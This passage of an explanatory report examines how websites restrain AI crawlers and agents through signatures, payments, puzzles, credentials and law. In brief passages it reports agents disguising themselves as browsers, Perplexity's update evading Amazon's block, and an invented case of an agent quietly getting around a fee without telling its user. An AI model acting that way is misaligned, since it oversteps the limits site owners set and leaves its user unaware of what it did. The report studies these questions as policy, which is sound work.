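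Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) became an official working-group draft on 1 September 2026, but the group can still change it. A companion proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an operator publish its bot's purpose and expected request rate. A site's owner could compare those details with the server's log.

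Signatures stop impostors from sending requests in an honest operator's name and damaging its reputation. They also let websites recognise a vendor across visits, so the vendor risks losing future access if its agents misbehave. But a signature doesn't make an agent behave well, and it can't identify an agent that doesn't sign. In the dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity, signatures could have confirmed the requests that Perplexity admitted to sending, but they couldn't have shown who sent the rest.

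Agents will sign their requests only if they benefit, and Wikimedia's tiered limits are a promising incentive. If a site allowed 500 anonymous requests an hour from each address and 5,000 signed ones, a crawler that hid its identity would need ten addresses to match one that signed. Large scrapers can afford ten addresses, so the gap between the two limits has to be big enough to matter to them.

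Agent operators do most of the work, because they have to manage keys and a directory. This is easy for OpenAI but a nuisance for a student running a small script. A signature also usually identifies the vendor rather than the user, so if one customer's agent misbehaves, the site must either block all of that vendor's agents or tolerate the bad one.

### Charging for pages

The web's designers set aside a response for payment in the 1990s. Alongside the familiar 404 for a missing page, a server can answer with 402, "Payment Required", but for decades there was no common way to pay. Cloudflare built one around it in July 2025, when it began a private test of a service called pay per crawl:

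1. A site's owner sets one price per page for the whole site and chooses which crawlers to admit free, charge or block.
2. A crawler asks for a page and gets a 402 response that states the price.
3. If the crawler's operator accepts, the crawler repeats its request with a line agreeing to that price. It can also state the most it will pay in its first request and save a step.
4. Cloudflare checks the crawler's signature, delivers the page and records the charge.
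5. Cloudflare later bills the operator and passes the money to the site's owner.

Websites could make up for lost visitors by charging automated ones for each page. In the earlier example of the woman buying a tent, the sites lost 4.37 cents because her assistant fetched 40 pages for her. A charge of about 0.11 cents a page would cover that loss. At that price, crawling a million pages would cost about $1,100. The assistant's vendor would then have a reason to fetch fewer pages, which robots.txt doesn't provide.

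No one appears to have published figures on what publishers have earned from pay per crawl. Cloudflare said in August 2025 that its customers were sending more than a billion 402 responses a day, but a 402 response only demands payment, and a crawler can ignore it and leave without the page. Direct contracts have a better record. TechSpot reports that several large technology companies now pay Wikimedia for access tailored to their needs.

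Charging crawlers addresses free riding by companies that would rather pay than lose access, but not by those that disguise themselves or buy a copy of the page from somebody else. A site also has little bargaining power if crawlers can get similar content elsewhere. The package registries have more, since a company whose software needs a particular package cannot replace it as easily.

AI companies would pay first and probably pass some of the cost on to their customers. The burden would be heaviest for researchers and new search engines, which would be charged the same price per page as the largest companies but wouldn't have the income to cover it.

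### Making the visitor's computer work

Anubis, a free program that Xe Iaso released in January 2025 after an Amazon crawler overloaded Iaso's own server, takes payment in computation instead of money. A visitor has to solve a small puzzle before seeing the site:

1. The server sends the browser a random string of text and a short program.
2. The program adds one number after another to the text and calculates a fingerprint of each result, until it finds a fingerprint that starts with enough zeros.
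3. The browser returns the winning number, which the server can check with a single calculation.
4. The server gives the browser a cookie that lets it in without another puzzle, typically for a week.

A common setting requires four zeros. Each character of the fingerprint has 16 possible values, so on average one try in 16⁴ = 65,536 succeeds. The table assumes that a computer makes a million tries a second and processor time costs 5 cents an hour.

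| Visitor | Tries needed | Processor time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 65,536 | 0.07 seconds | Almost nothing |
| Crawler that fetches a million pages with one cookie | 65,536 | 0.07 seconds | Almost nothing |
| Crawler that solves a new puzzle for each of a million pages | 65.5 billion | 18 hours | 91 cents |

Serving those million pages would cost the newspaper $100, at a hundredth of a cent each. The puzzle would have to be 110 times harder to cost the crawler's operator as much. A reader's laptop would then need about seven seconds to solve it, and a phone ten times slower would need more than a minute. Douceur identified this weakness in puzzles as a defence against Sybil attacks. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy made the same point in August 2025, when he estimated that a free cloud computer could solve the puzzles of all the roughly 11,500 sites then using Anubis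 in about six minutes.

Anubis has still helped many small sites, probably because numerous scrapers never run its puzzle program. Wikimedia noticed that only a fraction of its expensive traffic ran the code in its pages as browsers do. The puzzle therefore mainly tests whether the visitor has a full browser. In August 2025, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that some crawlers had begun solving the puzzles. An AI agent that controls a real browser would pass automatically.

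Proof of work helps against crude, high-volume scraping but is almost useless against a capable agent. Much of the burden falls on human readers, who lose time and battery life, and those with the oldest devices wait longest.

### How much of the web refuses AI bots?

Only a minority of websites refuse automated visitors, as the figures from DataDome and AnswerIndex showed. Liu and colleagues' figure of 14% for active blocking is close to AnswerIndex's figure for robots.txt bans on OpenAI's training crawler, but it is two years older and comes from a test of only two crawlers. Because so few sites used both methods against those crawlers, the share using at least one is probably higher than either figure.

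Whether a site wants to block AI crawlers depends largely on what the site is for. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) examined the robots.txt files of 569 startup companies on 7 October 2026. Only 18 (3.2%) blocked an AI training crawler, three blocked an AI search crawler, and 82% did not mention AI crawlers. These companies want AI products to recommend them, whereas a newspaper's pages are its product. Mehri and colleagues sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, so they have an interest in the subject, but they fixed their method before collecting the data.

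### Who else gets shut out?

Measures against AI bots also block other automated visitors. Before Liu and colleagues tested any crawler's name, 15% of the 10,000 sites refused their research tool, even though it presented itself as an ordinary browser. Such refusals make it harder to study how sites treat AI companies.

Some websites restrict archives because AI companies can take pages from them. In August 2025 Reddit said it would limit the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which preserves old copies of web pages, to little more than Reddit's home page, because AI companies had scraped Reddit posts from the archive. Common Crawl supplies data to both AI companies and academic researchers, and its crawler was the second most frequently blocked AI crawler in Mehri and colleagues' sample. A site that blocks it to avoid AI training also drops out of the researchers' data.

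People with disabilities can lose access too. Many cannot solve picture puzzles, and someone who uses a screen reader or only a keyboard may never move the mouse. A detection system that looks for human mouse movements, like the one in *FP-Agent*, could mistake them for a bot. Others may rely on an AI agent to fill in forms they find hard to use, so a site that blocks the agent also blocks them. JavaScript puzzles can also exclude people who have switched JavaScript off for privacy or security.

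Even a very accurate filter blocks many human page views on a large site. Wikimedia's sites get about 25 billion page views a month, about 65% of them from people. A filter that misjudged one human page view in 1,000 would block around 16 million a month. Petrillo and Müller acknowledge that measures against some bots can affect everybody who reuses Wikimedia's content. To limit the harm, Wikimedia exempts bots that its volunteer communities have approved, but few sites have communities that could vet bots.

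### Do a few intermediaries gain too much power?

Websites can run all of these mechanisms more easily through a large proxy such as Cloudflare, which classifies bots, sets the defaults for new sites, checks signatures and collects payments. Critics worry that a private company could end up deciding who may use automated tools to read the web. In its dispute with Perplexity, Cloudflare both made the accusation and ruled on it.

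Signatures don't remove this power. Cloudflare tells operators in its documentation to sign their requests only after it has verified their bot, so an unknown search engine with a valid key may still need Cloudflare's approval. Google and OpenAI can get any proxy's attention, while a newcomer has to apply to each proxy and wait. Enforcement that protects websites from AI companies could therefore also protect the largest of those companies from competition.

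The case for intermediaries is that a large crawler loses little when one site refuses it, but would lose a lot if much of the web did. A default shared by many sites makes that threat possible. It also helps people who would never configure a block themselves. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists, 59% of whom had never heard of robots.txt. Once they knew about it, 75% wanted to disallow AI crawlers. Yet of 293 artists' sites on Squarespace, a hosting service that offers a single button for this, only 17% had the option turned on.

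Site owners can also leave a proxy they dislike, and Web Bot Auth lets any server check a bot's signature by fetching the key from the operator's own domain. But the signature only identifies the operator. A small site still has to find out whether that operator behaves well, and the companies that see the most traffic have the best records of operators' behavior. The danger would be smaller if proxies published which bots they block and why, and let operators appeal.

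### Access without a name

Anonymous rate-limited credentials are one proposed way to restrain visitors without having an intermediary follow each of them around the web. Cloudflare described two versions in October 2025, building on an IETF system called Privacy Pass. They develop the idea behind Friedman and Resnick's sealed envelope, in which an authority signs an identifier without seeing it. In the simpler version, an agent might use a credential like this:

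1. An issuer checks that the agent's user qualifies, for example because the user has a paid account. It then signs a credential that contains a secret number it cannot see.
2. For each site and each day, the agent can turn the secret into a fixed number of different tokens, say 100.
3. The agent sends one token with each request, along with a mathematical proof that the token comes from a valid credential and is within the limit.
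4. The site checks the proof and whether it has seen the token before. An agent that wants a 101st page has to repeat a token, and the site refuses it.

The tokens look unrelated, so neither the site nor the issuer can tell which ones came from the same user. The site can still limit each credential to 100 pages a day. A vendor's customers would no longer share one reputation, because an agent that used up its allowance would lose only its own access.

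Limiting each credential to 100 pages a day restricts how much each user takes, whereas Wikimedia now has to ask users to limit themselves. The limit does not control what an agent does with a page afterwards, and someone with 1,000 credentials could still take 100,000 pages a day. The issuer therefore has to make credentials scarce, by charging for them or checking who applies, and either method excludes some honest people.

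The proposal does not eliminate intermediaries either. In the simpler version, whoever checks a token needs the issuer's secret key, so the issuer and the checker must be the same organisation or trust each other closely. A large proxy could easily fill both roles. It would know less about each visitor than it does today, but it would still decide who gets a credential.

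## Can law make crawler rules binding?

If a website cannot keep a company's bots out, a court or regulator can still penalise the company. American websites have had little success with this so far. Judges have refused to treat robots.txt as a legal barrier, or to bar a shopping agent from an online store under computer-crime law. In the European Union, a company that ignores robots.txt can lose the copyright exception that would otherwise make its copying lawful. A regulator there has also been able to fine AI companies since August 2026.

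### Is robots.txt a lock?

Section 1201(a) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure qualifies if it ordinarily requires people to apply information or a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A password requirement is a simple example.

The publisher Ziff Davis, whose sites include CNET and Mashable, argued that robots.txt qualifies too. It alleged that OpenAI encouraged site owners to use the file against GPTBot, found that obeying the file hindered OpenAI's work, and then reconfigured the crawler to ignore it. OpenAI (2025) replied that Ziff Davis had not described a measure that controls access.

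Judge Sidney Stein agreed with OpenAI on 15 December 2025. He wrote that robots.txt controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign does, in a passage Goldman quotes in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* Stein also held that ignoring a robots.txt request is not circumvention.

Ziff Davis tried to add that reputable companies set their crawlers to obey the file by default, so a crawler ignores it only if somebody has changed that setting. Three days later, Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, rejected this argument as well. The file stops a crawler only if the crawler's creator has chosen to make it read and follow the file. Even if most creators do so by custom, the file is still a request, not an access control. The standard's own wording supports this.

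Stein had to assume the allegations were true, so he did not decide whether OpenAI ignored the file. His orders appear to be the latest rulings on this argument, and they don't bind other judges. Ziff Davis kept some other claims, including one for contributory copyright infringement, according to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025).

Goldman points out that the ruling covers only section 1201, so it remains unclear whether robots.txt matters under other laws. A search of a large legal database found 17 cases that mentioned the file or similar instructions. For now, an American site owner who wants legal protection has more reason to require a login than to rely on robots.txt.

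### Contract and computer-access claims

A contract binds only those who agree to it. Amazon's customers accept its conditions when they open an account, but the operator of a crawler that reads public pages may never have agreed to any terms. Contract claims are therefore more promising against agents that log in than against bulk crawlers.

A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) does not require an agreement. A website's owner has to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. If each page costs the newspaper from earlier examples a hundredth of a cent to serve, it would have to serve 50 million pages before its serving costs alone reached $5,000, although the cost of investigating a breach can also count.

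*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the main test of both kinds of claim against an agent that acts for a user. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that shops inside customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay in the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). Amazon said that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. When Amazon blocked Comet, Perplexity released an update that evaded the block, according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. Amazon sued in November 2025.

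Amazon argued that an assistant with a shopper's permission still needs the store's. In its complaint, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), it called Comet's visits a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity answered that only its users had accessed Amazon's servers, and compared the assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. It also accused Amazon of suing to protect its advertising.

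Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company was liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had given permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused her order eight days later and cancelled it on 4 August.

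The appeals court's decision depended on how the assistant works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes:

1. The user asks the assistant to find a product.
2. The browser on the user's computer loads a page from Amazon.
3. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers return instructions, and the browser carries them out.

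Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the help of the assistant, which is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges also worried Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

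The ruling is narrow because the court assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. It left open claims in contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs such as trespass and negligence). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that a company could still be liable if it controlled its agent more closely or its servers contacted the website directly.

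This gives AI companies an incentive to run agents through users' own browsers rather than in the companies' data centres. The company then faces less legal risk under the CFAA, but websites find the agent harder to recognise because they see only a home internet address.

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected a further request from Amazon and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law, Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports. There appears to have been no ruling on the complaint by early December.

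Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, the evening before. It told shoppers that letting an unauthorised agent continue would violate conditions they had accepted. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, but evidently recognised it anyway, which few smaller shops could do.

### The European opt-out

European law gives the opt-out legal effect. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (analysing it by computer to find patterns), unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. For material on the public web, the reservation should be machine-readable, and robots.txt is the most common form, according to IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance*.

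Suppose a newspaper bans GPTBot in robots.txt and OpenAI copies its articles for training anyway. If a European court accepts the ban as a valid reservation of rights, OpenAI cannot use the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining, and needs a licence or another defence. In the United States, the copying could still be fair use, as a judge found in a case about Meta's AI training.

The opt-out protects copyrighted works, so it does little for a site whose main problem is an overloaded server. A separate exception lets research organisations and cultural institutions mine works for scientific research even if the owner objects.

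#### The Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including this opt-out. Companies can show that they meet this requirement by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code completed in July 2025. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counts 40 measures in the code, five of them on copyright.

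Companies that sign the copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that "read and follow" robots.txt. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu also covers crawlers that others run on a signatory's behalf. That partly answers Bannister's complaint about third-party scrapers, but it may not cover a company that buys an existing dataset, because the seller may not have crawled on that company's behalf. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* explains that signatories must also follow other suitable opt-out formats that standards bodies adopt. If the IETF adopted the new training signal, the signal could therefore carry more weight in Europe than a company's promise.

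The commitment concerns crawling for data mining and model training. It doesn't clearly cover a fetcher that opens one page to answer a user's question, so the dispute over browsers and crawlers remains open in Europe too.

| Company | Position on the Code |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed |
| xAI | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |
| Meta | Declined to sign |
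| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | Have not signed |

ByteDance, whose crawler ignored the bans on the Duke site, is not listed as a signatory in the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. Companies that do not sign must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that they respect copyright.

#### Who enforces it

The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Publishers who want damages have to bring copyright claims in national courts.

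The AI Office can also demand technical documents and summaries of training data, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes. This power may matter as much as the fines, because server logs can't show whether a company trained on a page, but a regulator can ask the company and fine it for a misleading answer.

### When does a penalty deter?

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money when the size of the penalty, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from the breach.

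Suppose that an AI company with a turnover of €2 billion can save €6 million in licence fees by crawling sites that have opted out. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €60 million. The company will be fined only if a site notices the crawling, somebody traces it to the company, and the regulator acts. The chances below are invented, and each assumes that the previous step has happened.

| | Crawler uses its own name | Crawler uses a false name |
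|---|---|---|
| A site notices | 50% | 50% |
| Somebody traces it to the company | 80% | 10% |
| The regulator imposes a fine | 25% | 25% |
| **Chance of a fine** | **10%** | **1.25%** |
| **Fine that would cancel the €6 million gain** | **€60 million** | **€480 million** |

Even the maximum fine only just cancels the gain when the crawler uses its own name. Under a false name, the company expects to lose €750,000 and gain €6 million. Damages, legal costs and lost customers would add to the company's losses, but a regulator may also impose much less than the maximum fine. A €15 million fine would cancel the gain only if the chance of being fined reached 40%.

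Better identification can therefore deter rule-breaking as much as a larger fine. Signed requests could help even though rule-breakers won't sign theirs, because if most honest crawlers signed, sites could examine unsigned requests more closely.

Large companies do respond to legal risk, as Meta did when it limited its BitTorrent uploads. Other operators have less to fear:

- An anonymous operator who rents home internet addresses may be impossible to name in a lawsuit.
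- A foreign scraping firm may have no assets where the court sits. If it can be made to pay only €50,000, a larger fine adds nothing.
- A person who runs an agent on an openly available model can be sued, but hardly anyone would bring a case over a few pages.

The chance of exposure also grows with the number of breaches. If each forbidden page carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing whoever took it, a person whose agent took one page would face little risk, but a company that took 10,000 would have a 63% chance of being exposed. Law is therefore better suited to bulk crawling than to small breaches by many separate agents, unless one party is responsible for all of those agents.

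### Who answers for an agent's breach?

Three parties might be responsible: the user who sets the task, the developer who trained the model, and the operator who runs the agent. One company is often both developer and operator. Someone who runs an open model at home is both user and operator.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning points to the user, at least under the CFAA. In a footnote, the judges said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon could close a customer's account or sue for breach of contract, but it has obvious reasons not to sue its customers. Users also can't easily prevent breaches, because they seldom see how an agent got a page.

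In comments published with McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman finds support for both sides in older cases. In a case about a remote video-recording service, the court held that customers made the copies because they pressed the button. But Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a software provider does for its users, and warns that this could lead to inconsistent rulings and expensive lawsuits.

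The law is even harder to apply when an agent breaks a rule on its own initiative. Suppose a user asks for some public records and the agent gets around the fee without telling anyone. The CFAA requires intentional access, but the user intended only to get the records. If the agent works as Comet does, its operator never contacted the site. The agent itself is not a person, so possibly nobody has broken that law. A negligence claim against the operator might succeed, since the court left tort claims open.

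Holding operators responsible would deter violations better than holding users responsible. If a million users' agents each avoided a €5 fee, no single user would be worth suing, but the operator would face a claim for €5 million and could correct all its agents at once.

The main objection is that website owners could use such liability to ban tools that benefit their customers. The Ninth Circuit said an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice", and Amazon has advertising to protect. Goldman worries that if every site's conditions had legal force, people could face serious liability for ordinary browsing. A narrower rule could make operators liable for disguising an agent or evading a block, but not for merely sending an agent the owner dislikes. It would still miss people who run open models themselves, because the developer has no control over an agent once somebody has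 downloaded the model.
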